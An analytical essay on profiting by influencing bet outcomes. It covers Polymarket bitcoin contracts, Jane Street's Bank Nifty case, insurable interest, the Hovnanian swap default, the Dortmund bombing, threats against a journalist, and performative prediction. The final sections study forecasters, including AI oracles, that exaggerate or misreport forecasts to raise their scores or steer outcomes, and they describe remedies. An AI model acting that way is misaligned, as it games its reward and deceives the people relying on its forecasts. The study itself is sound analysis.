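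That conclusion looks too strong, because the comparison covers the months before the five-minute launch, when traders may not yet have learned the method. An appendix to the study covers February to April 2026, when both contracts were running and every third five-minute close was also a fifteen-minute close. At 132 of these shared closes, the fifteen-minute bet was near even and the five-minute bet was not. Late order flow at those closes was about three times as high as at shared closes where neither bet was near even. Where only the five-minute bet was near even, it was about four times as high as that same baseline. The samples are small, but traders appear to have moved the price to win fifteen-minute bets too.

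Longer contracts give traders fewer chances to win by moving the price. About 4% of fifteen-minute contracts were near even odds ten seconds before the close, compared with 6% of five-minute contracts, and each day has only a third as many fifteen-minute contracts. Kalshi has run fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver since August 2026, so the question no longer concerns only bitcoin.

### Settling on an average

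Dai and colleagues recommended longer contracts in the abstract of their first version, posted on 30 June 2026. Polymarket instead replaced single prices with the average over the preceding 30 seconds on 7 August, and extended the period to 60 seconds a week later.

In the simple model, a push that lasts for the final ten seconds now lifts the settlement price by only a sixth as much. The trader's profit becomes

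Nλx/6 − λx²/2

The best x falls from N to N/6. Her contracts then gain λN²/36 and the push costs λN²/72, leaving a profit of λN²/72. This is one thirty-sixth of the λN²/2 she made before, because each unit she buys adds a sixth as much to her contracts' payoff and she buys a sixth as many units. In the earlier example, her profit drops from 5,000 dollars to 139.

With all-or-nothing contracts too, her cost rises with the square of the price move. To move the average by 3 basis points, she has to move bitcoin by 18 basis points for those ten seconds, which costs 5,400 dollars instead of 150.

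She could instead push throughout the minute. If the price falls back after every ten seconds and she pushes it up again each time, she makes six profits that together come to a sixth of the old profit. If a single purchase at the start of the minute kept the price up until settlement, averaging would not hurt her. The protection from averaging therefore depends on other traders undoing her push within the minute, or on the risk that bitcoin moves against her in the meantime.

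The table shows what happened on either side of the switch. The two later periods are 79 days each.

| | February–April, single price | May–August, single price | August–October, 60-second average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in last-slice order flow since 2025 | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| Late jump in near-even cycles, compared with the rest | 3.9 times | 3.3 times | No clear difference |
| Favourites at 90% or more that lost after a push against them | 34% | 27% | 2.5% |
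| The same favourites in normal cycles | 1.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The bottom half of the table is weak evidence of anyone's motives, because a late burst of real news also counts for only a sixth as much under the new rule, and Dai and colleagues now measure the favourite's odds a minute before the close instead of ten seconds before. The second row is better evidence. It shows that traders stopped concentrating their last-second bitcoin orders in cycles where a Polymarket contract was near even, which would be expected if those orders had been meant to win the contract.

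Little evidence suggests that manipulators started pushing the price earlier in the minute. Net order flow rose by about 9% in one of the earlier ten-second slices and by less in two others, but it rose no more in near-even cycles than in others. Cycles with unusually one-sided trading over the whole minute still produced more upsets. Favourites at 90% or more lost 8.8% of the cycles in which such trading ran against them, compared with 1.8% of normal cycles. But bettors' winnings were about the same in both, at 5,700 and 5,600 dollars a cycle, so nobody seems to have made extra money from the upsets.

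### Could the late orders have been hedges?

A dealer who has sold "up" contracts loses if bitcoin rises, and can protect herself by buying bitcoin. If many dealers did this just before the close, they could push the price past the contract's threshold without meaning to. The switch to averaging can't rule this out, because it also removed most of the dealers' reason to hedge in the last ten seconds, by which time five-sixths of the settlement price is already fixed.

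Dai and colleagues reject hedging as an explanation partly because dealers had too little at risk. In cycles with an upward push, dealers had sold about 1,350 more "up" contracts than they had bought, so they could lose at most about $1,400 and would be unlikely to buy $1.7 million of bitcoin to cover that.

This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a full hedge would be that large. Bitcoin typically moved about 2 basis points in the final ten seconds, enough to take a contract from 50 cents to about 84. A dealer would lose about $460 on 1,350 contracts, and would need over $2 million of bitcoin to gain as much from that move. But fees of one basis point each way would cost her about $440, nearly as much as the loss she was hedging against, so few dealers would bother.

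The timing of the orders is better evidence against hedging. Dealers' exposure built up steadily through the five minutes, so a careful hedger would have bought bitcoin steadily too. Yet 215 seconds into these cycles, net buying on Binance was slightly negative, at -$46,000, and nearly all of the buying came in the last ten seconds. Dai and colleagues add that a contract at 90 cents or more barely responds to bitcoin's price, which leaves little to hedge in the cycles with the most striking upsets. That is true at 99 cents but less so at 90. Hedging may explain some of the late orders, but probably not most of them.

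### Picking manipulators by their profits

Dai and colleagues applied their rule to the 79 days before the switch and found 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in manipulated cycles. In the 79 days after it, the same wallets made $8,000 in such cycles, and their profit per cycle fell from $3,168 to $6.

Some of that fall would have happened anyway. If people picked out for winning their bets were merely lucky, they will do no better than average next time. Suppose a thousand people each make 100 fair bets of 100 dollars at even odds. About 28 of them will finish at least 2,000 dollars ahead and would count as manipulators under the study's rule.

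Luck would also produce two other patterns that look like evidence of cheating. Wallets chosen for their profits in manipulated cycles would roughly break even in normal ones, as the 821 did. And because one bettor's gain is another's loss, the bettors who remain after the winners are removed will have lost money as a group, whether or not anyone cheated.

The study gives a rough measure of how much luck and ordinary skill could account for. Dai and colleagues applied the same profit rule to the cycles after the switch that had the most one-sided trading over the full minute, where they saw little sign of manipulation. The rule picked out 184 wallets, which made 1.1 million dollars in those cycles. Betting volume per cycle was about 1.6 times as high before the switch, so the equivalent figure for the earlier period is about 1.8 million dollars, or about a quarter of the 7.4 million.

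The comparison is crude because the two sets of cycles are defined differently, but it suggests most of the earlier profit came from a real advantage that disappeared with the single-price rule. The drop from 7.4 million to 8,000 dollars exaggerates the effect. A fairer test would choose the wallets from the first half of the period before the switch and measure what they earned in the second half. Only 323 of the 921 wallets traded the contract after the change, which is consistent with manipulators losing their method, but lucky gamblers also stop trading.

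### Jane Street and the Bank Nifty

The bitcoin study used detailed trading records that did not name the traders. In a case in India, the regulator knows who made the trades, but their purpose is disputed. In an interim order in July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) barred the New York trading firm Jane Street from the country's securities markets and accused it of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. SEBI put the unlawful gains at 48.4 billion rupees, about 567 million dollars. It let the firm resume trading later that month, after the firm placed that sum in escrow.

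SEBI's main example is 17 January 2024, when Bank Nifty options expired. It alleges that Jane Street spent the morning buying 43.7 billion rupees of bank shares and futures, which held the index up. Meanwhile the firm built an options position that would gain if the index fell, with an exposure equal to 321 billion rupees. In the afternoon it sold what it had bought, and the index dropped. By SEBI's account, the firm lost 0.6 billion rupees on the shares and futures and made 7.3 billion on the options.

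Unlike the bitcoin pushes, the alleged morning purchases moved the price at which Jane Street entered its options, rather than the later settlement price. SEBI also alleges that the firm traded heavily towards the close on expiry days to move the index that determined its options' payout, which would be the manipulation Kumar and Seppi described.

The simple model also applies to the morning pattern, because a trader who takes a position at a distorted price gains when the distortion goes away. Her gain is Nλx and her loss is λx²/2, so the gain is 2N/x times the loss. The alleged options exposure was 7.3 times the purchases, which implies a gain about 15 times the loss. In SEBI's figures, the ratio is 12. But a firm that simply expected bank shares to fall could have similar numbers, so we can't tell from the fit why Jane Street traded as it did.

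Jane Street denies manipulation and has described its trades as index arbitrage, or profiting from a gap between the price of options and the price of the shares behind them. An arbitrageur normally keeps the two sides about equal in size, so the sevenfold imbalance is the strongest part of SEBI's case. *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026) reports that the firm relies on surveillance reports by the National Stock Exchange in its argument to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI.

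The firm repeated its denial at a hearing in early October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). It also wants order logs and details of who took the other side of its trades. SEBI replied that the firm already had enough material and should explain its trading, as Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026) reports. On 21 October, more than a year after the interim order, the tribunal reserved its decision on the request for records, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026).

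SEBI has pursued similar cases against smaller traders. *High Frequency Manipulation at Futures Expiry* (Agarwalla, Jacob and Varma, 2014) examines one from September 2012, which involved the settlement price of cash-settled futures on a single company's shares. In September 2026 SEBI acted against two related firms that it accuses of distorting prices with futures trades to profit on options. They allegedly chose smaller, less liquid stocks, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026). In the simple model, profit rises in proportion to λ, so an illiquid stock is the better target for a given stake, but it is difficult to find enough people to take the other side of the options.

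## Stakes in accidents, defaults and attacks

Most projects are easier to spoil than to complete, because many things must go right for them to succeed and a single failure can stop them. Someone who can affect such a project can therefore do more to win a bet on its failure than a bet on its success. The price of bitcoin is different, because a trader can push it down about as easily as up.

### One failure is enough

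Suppose a bridge opens on time only if ten jobs all finish on schedule, and each job independently has a 95% chance of finishing on schedule. The chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A worker who makes certain that her own job finishes on time raises that chance to 0.95⁹, or about 63%. If she makes certain that her job finishes late, the chance drops to zero. Her capability is therefore about 0.032 when she helps and 0.60 when she sabotages, roughly nineteen times as much.

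If helping and sabotage each cost her 3,000 dollars, including the expected penalty, she needs about 95,200 contracts on success for helping to be profitable, compared with about 5,000 contracts on failure for sabotage.

More generally, if each job succeeds with probability s, sabotaging one job changes the probability of an on-time opening s/(1 − s) times as much as securing it, however many jobs there are. This ratio rises as the jobs become more reliable. With jobs that are 99.5% reliable, the bridge opens on time 95% of the time and the ratio is 199. Contracts on a late opening then cost about 5 cents, so the saboteur also gets the long odds at which intervention most outperforms forecasting.

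Backups reduce the saboteur's advantage. If a second crew can take over any late job, the saboteur has to stop both crews. Sabotage also tends to carry a heavier penalty than help and to make people feel guiltier. The gap in break-even stakes is therefore usually smaller than the gap in capability.

### Insurance and the interest rule

Insuring people against a loss can make them less careful to prevent it, which is the original meaning of moral hazard. Suppose an owner's house is worth 300,000 dollars, and a yearly inspection that costs 200 dollars cuts the chance of a fire from 0.3% to 0.2%. Without insurance, the inspection saves her 300 dollars a year on average, so she should pay for it. With full cover, it saves her nothing. The insurer could leave part of the loss with her, but the inspection would pay for itself only if she bore more than 200,000 dollars of it, which would leave less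 than a third of the house's value insured.

A fully insured owner has no financial reason to prevent a fire or to start one. If she could insure her 300,000-dollar house for 400,000 dollars, a fire would earn her 100,000. A stranger who insured it would gain the whole payout.

The doctrine of insurable interest deals with both cases by allowing people to insure only against events that would cause them a loss. In eighteenth-century London, people took out policies on the lives of public figures they had no connection with, and Parliament responded with the *Life Assurance Act 1774*. According to its preamble, such policies had "introduced a mischievous kind of gaming". The Act voided any insurance on a life or other event in which the beneficiary had no interest, required the policy to name the beneficiary, and limited the payout to the value of that person's interest. It exempted genuine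 insurance on ships and goods.

The limit on payouts also weakens the motive to kill the insured person, although the preamble is about gambling and doesn't mention murder. If a debtor who owes 1,000 pounds dies penniless, a policy for 1,000 pounds only makes up the lender's loss. A policy for 5,000 pounds would leave the lender 4,000 pounds better off.

The insurable interest rule works less well where nobody can put a price on the loss, as with the death of a husband or wife, and people have committed murder to collect on life insurance they bought for that purpose. An insurable interest can also end after the policy begins, and the policy can continue without it. English courts decided in 1854 that a policyholder needs an interest only at the start, so a lender may keep a policy on a debtor's life after the debtor has repaid him.

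### Lenders who gain from default

A credit default swap works like insurance on a loan or bond, except that the buyer doesn't have to stand to lose anything from a default. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults. Many buyers are lenders who want protection, but others have lent nothing and are betting on a default.

Even a real lender can end up wanting the borrower to fail. Legal scholars call a lender an empty creditor if she can still use her rights as a lender to push a company into bankruptcy but no longer loses from it. *Credit Default Swaps and the Empty Creditor Problem* (Bolton and Oehmke, 2010) models how such lenders behave.

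Suppose a struggling company owes a lender 100 million dollars. It could repay 70 million if she let it keep operating, but she would get only 40 million in bankruptcy. Without a swap, she should accept any offer above 40 million. With a swap that pays her 20 million if the company defaults and they reach no agreement, she will hold out for 60 million, and a deal is still possible. If the swap pays 50 million, she gets 90 million in bankruptcy, more than the company can offer, so she lets it fail, which destroys 30 million dollars of value.

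The smaller swap can do some good. A company that has the money may pretend it can't pay, and an uninsured lender might settle for little more than 40 million. The swap raises that to 60 million, so the company gains less by pretending. Lenders who expect to recover more will also finance projects they would otherwise turn down.

In the model, though, lenders buy too much protection even when sellers price it fairly, because the lenders don't bear the full cost of a failed negotiation. Bolton and Oehmke oppose taking away insured lenders' votes, since that would also remove the benefit of the protection. They think making lenders disclose their swaps could help.

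The evidence that empty creditors cause bankruptcies is mixed. Bolton and Oehmke list suspicious cases, including YRC, an American trucking company that restructured its debt at the last minute after the Teamsters union threatened to protest outside hedge funds' offices. The funds were allegedly blocking the deal to collect on their swaps. But *Distressed Debt Restructuring in the Presence of Credit Default Swaps*, which covers American companies from 2007 to mid-2011, found no evidence that access to credit insurance made companies more likely to go bankrupt instead of reaching an agreement. It also found higher recovery prices after debt exchanges at companies where empty creditors were more likely, as the bargaining half of the theory predicts. Colonnello, Efing and Zucchi (2019), in *Shareholder Bargaining Power and the Emergence of Empty Creditors*, found more default insurance on companies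 with powerful shareholders, where lenders most need bargaining power.

### Hovnanian's planned default

In the Hovnanian dispute, a lender paid a company to default. GSO, part of the investment firm Blackstone, bought swaps that would pay out if the American homebuilder Hovnanian missed a payment. GSO then offered Hovnanian refinancing at below-market rates on the condition that it miss a payment.

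The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2018) describes the plan, in which a Hovnanian subsidiary would buy $26 million of the company's 8% bonds and Hovnanian would skip the half-year's interest it owed that subsidiary on 1 May 2018. The interest was $1.04 million, just above the $1 million missed payment needed to trigger the swaps but far too little to put the company's other debts in default. Hovnanian had the money to pay and would pay every other bondholder.

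GSO also arranged to increase the payout. A swap seller owes the difference between a bond's face value and the price of the company's cheapest bond, so the refinancing included new bonds that paid only 5% until 2040 and would trade well below face value. GSO could lend at a low rate because it expected to profit on the swaps.

Much of that profit would have come from Solus, a hedge fund that had sold $260.5 million of protection because it thought Hovnanian was less likely to default than the market believed. If the cheapest bond had traded at half its face value, Solus would have owed about $130 million. Solus seems to have judged Hovnanian's finances correctly, but that didn't protect it once somebody had paid for a default.

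Solus also offered Hovnanian a cheap loan, with a clause that would have put the company in default to Solus if it triggered the swaps. Hovnanian, which held no swaps, was in effect taking bids from both sides of the bet, and it accepted GSO's.

Solus sued, but the court declined to block the deal. It found that money could make up for any loss, and that the industry could rewrite its contracts to deal with planned defaults. In April, staff at the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, warned in their *Statement on Manufactured Credit Events* (2018) that manufactured defaults "may constitute market manipulation". Hovnanian missed the May payment, then made it at the end of the month. According to Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Solus Settle Fight Over Hovnanian CDS Trade* (2018), Solus dropped its lawsuit and Hovnanian kept the cheap financing. As a result, no court ruled on whether the plan was manipulation.

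ISDA's *2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement* (2019) changed the standard definition of a failure to pay in credit default swap contracts, to deal with defaults that trigger the swaps but barely affect the company. The change took effect in January 2020, according to Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Briefing* (2020).

Lenders can also intervene to prevent a payout. Bloomberg reports that traders believed one hedge fund had designed its loan to the newspaper chain McClatchy so that people who had bet against a default would profit. Company debts are therefore an exception to the rule that causing a failure is easier than preventing one, at least for anyone with money to lend.

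### The Dortmund bus bombing

On 11 April 2017, three bombs packed with metal pins exploded beside the team bus of Borussia Dortmund, a German football club listed on the stock exchange. They injured the defender Marc Bartra and a police officer. The bomber was Sergej W., a 28-year-old electrician who had borrowed money to buy put options on the club's shares. A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price falls. Letters at the scene falsely claimed the attack for Islamic State.

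Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Get-Rich-Quick Scheme That Almost Killed a German Soccer Team* reports that the attacker's options cost about 40,000 euros and could have made him at most 570,000, if the shares had become worthless. According to Firstpost, prosecutors at the verdict cited 26,000 euros of options and a hoped-for gain of half a million. The Belgian broadcaster BRF reports that he claimed to have expected a few tens of thousands.

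The options would have paid their holder half a million euros only if the club's shares had lost almost all their value. MPR News (2017) reports that the options gave the right to sell at 5.20 euros. If that price applied to all of them, a maximum payout of 570,000 euros implies options on about 110,000 shares. With a share price of 4 euros at expiry, the holder would have received about 132,000 euros, before subtracting what the options cost. To receive 500,000 euros, he needed the price to fall to roughly 60 cents.

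According to DW's *Dortmund bus bomb suspect wanted 'to get rich'* (2017), prosecutors argued in the indictment that the shares would have fallen significantly if the bombs had killed or seriously injured several players, because the club could not have competed. The bomber denied wanting to hurt anyone. He testified that he got the idea after the 2015 Paris attacks, when he noticed French share prices had fallen.

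The next day, Dortmund's shares fell 2% and then more than recovered. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that he sold most of the options at a loss, while World Soccer Talk (2018) reports that prosecutors alleged a gain of 5,900 euros. Dortmund played the postponed match that evening and lost. investingLive's *Disturbing news about the German football bombing last week* reports that the defeat moved the shares more than the bombs had.

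The bomber's trades helped investigators find him. An Austrian who traded sports shares noticed someone buying 60,000 put options on a stock that few people traded, and emailed the club's lawyer. The bank's records showed that one purchase had come from the team's hotel, where the bomber was staying, a few hours before the attack. Police arrested him ten days after the attack. DW's *BVB bus attacker handed 14-year sentence* (2018) reports that in November 2018 a court convicted him on 28 counts of attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

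The attack was a bad investment. For someone who valued 14 years of freedom at a million euros, a 50% chance of conviction would have cancelled out nearly all of the largest possible gain. But the players were in the same danger whether or not the bomber had calculated this correctly.

### The Policy Analysis Market

Fear of such attacks had already stopped one market before it opened. In 2003 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was preparing the Policy Analysis Market, where traders would have bet on political, economic and military developments in the Middle East. On 28 July Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced it as a market in terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day.

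Critics feared that terrorists would bet on attacks and then carry them out. They also feared that terrorists would deliberately lose money on false bets to hide their plans.

The economist Robin Hanson, who had helped design the market, replied in 2006. He accepted that attacks can move prices, as airline shares fell on 11 September 2001. But he knew of nobody who had profited from sabotage through a financial market, and a thorough study of trading before the 2001 attacks had found nothing suspicious. The closest case he found was Roger Duronio, an employee of the brokerage PaineWebber who spent 20,000 dollars on options in 2002 and then set off destructive code in a thousand of its computers. The code did 3 million dollars of damage, but backup systems saved the data, the share price didn't fall, and investigators soon caught Duronio.

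Hanson thought secrecy explained why such cases were so rare. Someone able to commit sabotage seldom has much money to bet, and anyone with the money risks exposure each time he approaches a possible saboteur. Share prices also move for many other reasons, so an investor would need a series of attacks to be reasonably sure of a profit. Markets like DARPA's would be worse places to try this because little money changed hands in them, and the organisers could let investigators see who made each trade.

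Hanson answered the second fear with the same argument as in his work with Oprea, that misleading trades end up paying for better research. But he conceded that if terrorists saved their largest attacks for the times when the forecast was most wrong, the market could become more accurate on average and still miss the attacks that mattered most.

The Dortmund attack fits his account well, since the bomber made little or nothing and his trades helped to convict him. But Duronio and the Dortmund bomber were both caught, and a list of known cases would not include a successful saboteur whose trades nobody noticed.

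### Larger markets, direct bets

Hanson's point about small stakes no longer holds. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) reports that by March 2026, bettors had wagered more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel on one day. Markets on war have grown this large although US law lets the derivatives regulator ban such contracts. One person, who claimed a $900,000 loss, threatened Fabian over it. If that figure was true, an act with a one-in-ten chance of changing the result was worth $90,000 to the bettors, before costs and penalties.

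A binary contract also removes most of the uncertainty that Hanson relied on. The Dortmund bomber could set off his bombs but had little control over the share price. A contract on whether somebody would attack the bus would have paid him in full. One person can cause a single attack, and Hanson acknowledged that sabotage might be a greater problem in markets on smaller matters that one person could influence, such as a company project.

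His argument about secrecy is weaker when the bettors can affect the event themselves. In February 2026, Israeli prosecutors indicted a military reservist and a civilian for allegedly using classified information to bet before the war with Iran in June 2025. Orato's *Prediction markets pay dividends on war & people's misery* (2026) quotes one airman who told interrogators that "the entire air force is betting". That is an exaggeration, but even a few airmen with bets on the timing of a strike would have both a financial motive to change it and the means to do so, and nobody would need to recruit them. Neither the Israeli defendants nor the American soldier who allegedly won over 400,000 dollars on the Maduro operation is accused of changing a military action to win a bet.

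The argument from traceability is stronger, since prosecutors did find these people. But they were soldiers and people close to them, and their access to secrets narrowed the search. A stranger betting from an anonymous account is harder to identify.

### Threatening the person who writes the record

Bettors threatened Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, because they could profit from a change in his reporting without affecting the war. On 10 March 2026 he reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh, outside Jerusalem, without injuring anyone. Under Polymarket's rules, a missile strike on Israeli soil that day would settle the bet as "yes", but an intercepted missile would not count. People who had bet "no" therefore wanted him to write that only fragments of an intercepted missile had fallen.

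They began with polite emails asking for a correction. Fabian replied that footage showed a full warhead exploding. Somebody then circulated a fabricated email in which he appeared to agree to the change. An acquaintance offered another journalist a share of his winnings if the journalist could persuade Fabian. On 15 March a man calling himself Haim sent Fabian threats on WhatsApp that mentioned his neighbourhood and family, and offered him money to change the report. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the *Washington Post* reviewed one of the messages, which gave him 90 minutes to "update the lie". Fabian went to the police and did not change his report.

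In Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026), Mike Masnick suggests that the gamblers thought it cheaper to threaten a journalist than to accept a lost bet. The timing made threats more likely. Before 10 March, someone holding "no" contracts could still hope to profit by forecasting well. Once the missile had landed, it was too late to forecast or alter the event, so the only way to win was to change the record. Sending messages cost almost nothing, and with 900,000 dollars at stake, even a 1% chance that the journalist, Fabian, would give in was worth 9,000 dollars.

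This pressure can arise whenever an exchange settles bets from news reports, and the people pressured may not know that the bet exists. Fabian resisted, but he worries that other journalists might accept a share of the winnings. A bribe may be harder to detect than a threat, because a reporter who takes the money has no reason to call the police.

Hanson expected investigators to be able to see who had traded, but Haim boasted to Fabian that the bettors "know who you are, you don't know who they are". Polymarket condemned the threats but did not answer when *The Times of Israel* asked whether it could help identify the suspects. Later that day, it announced that it had banned the accounts of everyone involved and would pass their information to the authorities.

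## Forecasts that change what they forecast

The bettors who threatened Fabian needed somebody else to change a published report. A forecaster whose readers act on her numbers can change an outcome herself by choosing which number to publish. This takes almost no extra effort, because she has to publish a number anyway. Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for a forecast that changes the probability of the event it forecasts.

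Forecasting a bank run can change the chance of one, since depositors withdraw their money when they expect others to do so. Suppose a newspaper's forecaster publishes the chance that a certain bank will suffer a run, and two forecasts would prove accurate. If she publishes 10%, most depositors stay calm and the chance is 10%. If she publishes 50%, enough of them withdraw to make the chance 50%. Under the quadratic score, an accurate forecast p earns 1 − p(1 − p) on average, so she expects 0.91 for the first and 0.75 for the second. To maximize her expected score, she should publish 10%, which is also better for the bank.

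For a weaker bank, the two accurate forecasts might be 50% and 90%. Their expected scores are 0.75 and 0.91, so the forecaster does better by publishing 90%, which makes a run 40 percentage points more likely than publishing 50% would. If a full score is worth 1,000 dollars, she gains 160 dollars on average. She is also hard to punish, because nine in ten of the banks she rates at 90% will suffer a run, and an honest expert's record would look the same. Her cost and expected penalty are both almost zero, so the break-even stake is close to zero.

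### When the best-paid forecast is wrong

The forecaster in that example at least publishes a number that comes true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that a forecaster who can influence the outcome usually earns most by being inaccurate as well. In their version of the bank run, a forecast of p makes the true chance

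p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are accurate. On the quadratic score, the first and last earn 0.91 and the middle one earns 0.76. But a forecaster who announces that a run is certain does better than any of them. Her announcement raises the true chance to 94.6%, and she expects 0.946. The best-paid forecast is an exaggeration, and it is also the one that does the bank most harm.

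A short calculation shows where the error comes from. Let q be the true chance once the forecast p is public. The expected score is 1 − q + 2pq − p². Suppose a small increase in the forecast raises q by s times as much. The score then stops rising where

p − q = s(p − ½)

The left side is the error in the forecast. It is zero only if the forecast has no influence (s = 0) or the best forecast is 50%. Otherwise the forecaster accepts some error to make the event more predictable.

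*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies a simple kind of influence, in which the true chance moves part of the way from its natural value towards the forecast. The table shows this for an event with a natural chance of 70%.

| How far the chance moves towards the forecast | Best-paid forecast | Resulting true chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 70% | 70% | 0.790 |
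| 20% of the way | 76.7% | 71.3% | 0.793 |
| 30% of the way | 85% | 74.5% | 0.799 |
| 40% of the way | 100% | 82% | 0.820 |

A forecast of 70% would be accurate in every row and earn 0.790. With 20% influence, exaggerating gains the forecaster only about a quarter of a cent on a one-dollar score, so scruples might stop her. With 40% influence, it gains her 3 cents, and she says the outcome is certain when it isn't.

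Chan proves that a forecaster gains by shading her forecast under every strictly proper scoring rule, unless the natural chance is zero, one half or one. Which way she should shade it depends on how people react to the forecast. If supporters stay at home when their candidate looks sure to win, a confident forecast makes the election less predictable, and the forecaster scores better by moving her forecast towards 50%.

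Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a yes-or-no event and the quadratic score, the error of the highest-scoring forecast is at most the forecast's distance from 50% multiplied by its greatest influence on the true chance. If a one-point change in the forecast never moves the true chance by more than 0.2 points, the error is at most 10 points. The errors in the table's second and third rows equal this limit. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated events with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly drawn patterns of influence. The average error, measured as the straight-line distance between the forecast probabilities and the true ones, was 0.10.

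For yes-or-no events, a principal who knows the maximum influence can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as she likes, but the rule is awkward to use. One rule that keeps the error below about 0.7 percentage points when the influence is at most 0.5 penalizes a small mistake about 360 times as heavily near a probability of two-thirds as near one half. Every rule with this accuracy provably has a similar imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error, and the smallest achievable error grows in proportion to the influence.

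A rule that makes the forecaster accurate can still reward her for a harmful forecast. If any of several forecasts would come true once she made it, she earns more from one of the extreme ones, which may be the forecast of a bank run.

### Removing the reward for certainty

The quadratic score gives the forecaster a reason to steer the outcome only because it penalizes uncertainty as well as error. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) therefore proposes penalizing only the forecast's error, (p − q)². The principal doesn't know q, but she can estimate the error if one forecast covers many similar cases.

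Suppose a forecaster says that 10% of 100 similar loans will default, and 14 do. The squared gap is 0.04², or 0.0016. Luck alone would produce some gap, so the principal subtracts 0.14 × 0.86/99, or about 0.0012, and charges for the remaining 0.0004. On average, this leaves exactly the squared difference between the forecast and the true default probability. An accurate forecast then earns the same at 10% as at 90%, so the forecaster has no reason to frighten lenders into causing defaults, or to avoid doing so. The method needs at least two cases under the same forecast, so it can't score the forecast of a single bank run.

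Chan's remedy is to pay forecasters a flat fee and audit them. Honesty then pays best, provided that a forecast is more likely to fail an audit the further it is from the natural chance. Adding audits to the quadratic score helps less. In the bottom row of the table, an average fine equal to the squared distance from the natural chance lowers the best-paid forecast from 100% to about 77%, and no finite fine brings it down to 70%. Under the flat fee, the auditor still needs some way to tell what would have happened without the forecast, and the forecaster has little reason to do research. Chan also doubts that anyone knows how to impose an audit penalty on a software system.

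A principal who builds the forecaster can change how it learns instead. Oesterheld and colleagues consider training that adjusts the next forecast to match the last outcome, ignoring how the forecast affected that outcome. Under suitable conditions this leads to an accurate forecast. In their bank example, the forecast is repeatedly replaced with the true chance of a run that it produced. It ends up at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above. The system isn't trained to cause a run, but a first forecast above 60% can still lead to one.

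### Scoring forecasts nobody reads

Some events have no accurate forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast above 70% brings the risk down to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%, so every forecast is wrong. A system that keeps correcting itself from recent results swings across the threshold repeatedly. A system that maximises its quadratic score settles on exactly 70%. Its expected score there is 0.87, because the patient gets no extra care and probably dies, whereas a forecast that triggered the care would score less than 0.59 on average.

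Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, propose scoring only the forecasts that nobody sees. Their proposal is for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. On a small, random share of occasions, the oracle's answer goes to an automated checker instead of to people, and the checker scores it against what happens. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. The oracle can't tell in advance which case it faces, so it does best to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer.

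In the hospital, the system forecasts a 90% risk if no one reads its answer, because the patient then gets no extra care. When the doctors do read it, they step in and the risk falls to 20%, so the forecast turns out to be wrong but the patient is better off. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the general point that people who ask about future risks want answers that prevent what they predict. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the system's incentive to steer the outcome disappears because what happens after people read the answer has no effect on its reward.

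The drawback is that somebody has to hide real forecasts, which in the hospital means some patients miss the care a forecast would have brought them. If the unit hides one forecast in 100, the system also gets only one score for every 100 answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids hiding real forecasts by simulating the hidden occasions in the world model the system plans with, but the system's answers then depend on how good that model is. In both versions, the system predicts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. This is useful to a doctor who wants a warning, but a depositor wants to know whether the bank will survive now that everyone has read the newspaper.

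### Advice about options not taken

The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, the risk with extra care and the risk without it. If the forecasts affect the patient only through the choice of care, neither can change the risk it describes. Boeken and colleagues compare this to climate projections, which give a temperature for each level of emissions. They prove that a correct conditional forecast always exists when forecasts affect the outcome only through the response to them.

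But the forecaster can still influence which option the hospital chooses. If she honestly reports a 20% chance of death with care and 90% without, the hospital gives the care, and she expects a quadratic score of 0.84. If she reports 95% with care and 90% without, the hospital withholds it, and she expects 0.91 for her accurate 90% forecast. Nobody finds out that she lied about the care, because the patient never receives it.

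Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, were the first to analyse this problem formally. They proved that if the principal always takes the option with the highest chance of success, no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats success and failure alike) gives the forecaster the right incentives. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, give the example of a television network choosing between two new shows for one slot. The network will never learn how many people would have watched the show it rejects, so it cannot check that forecast.

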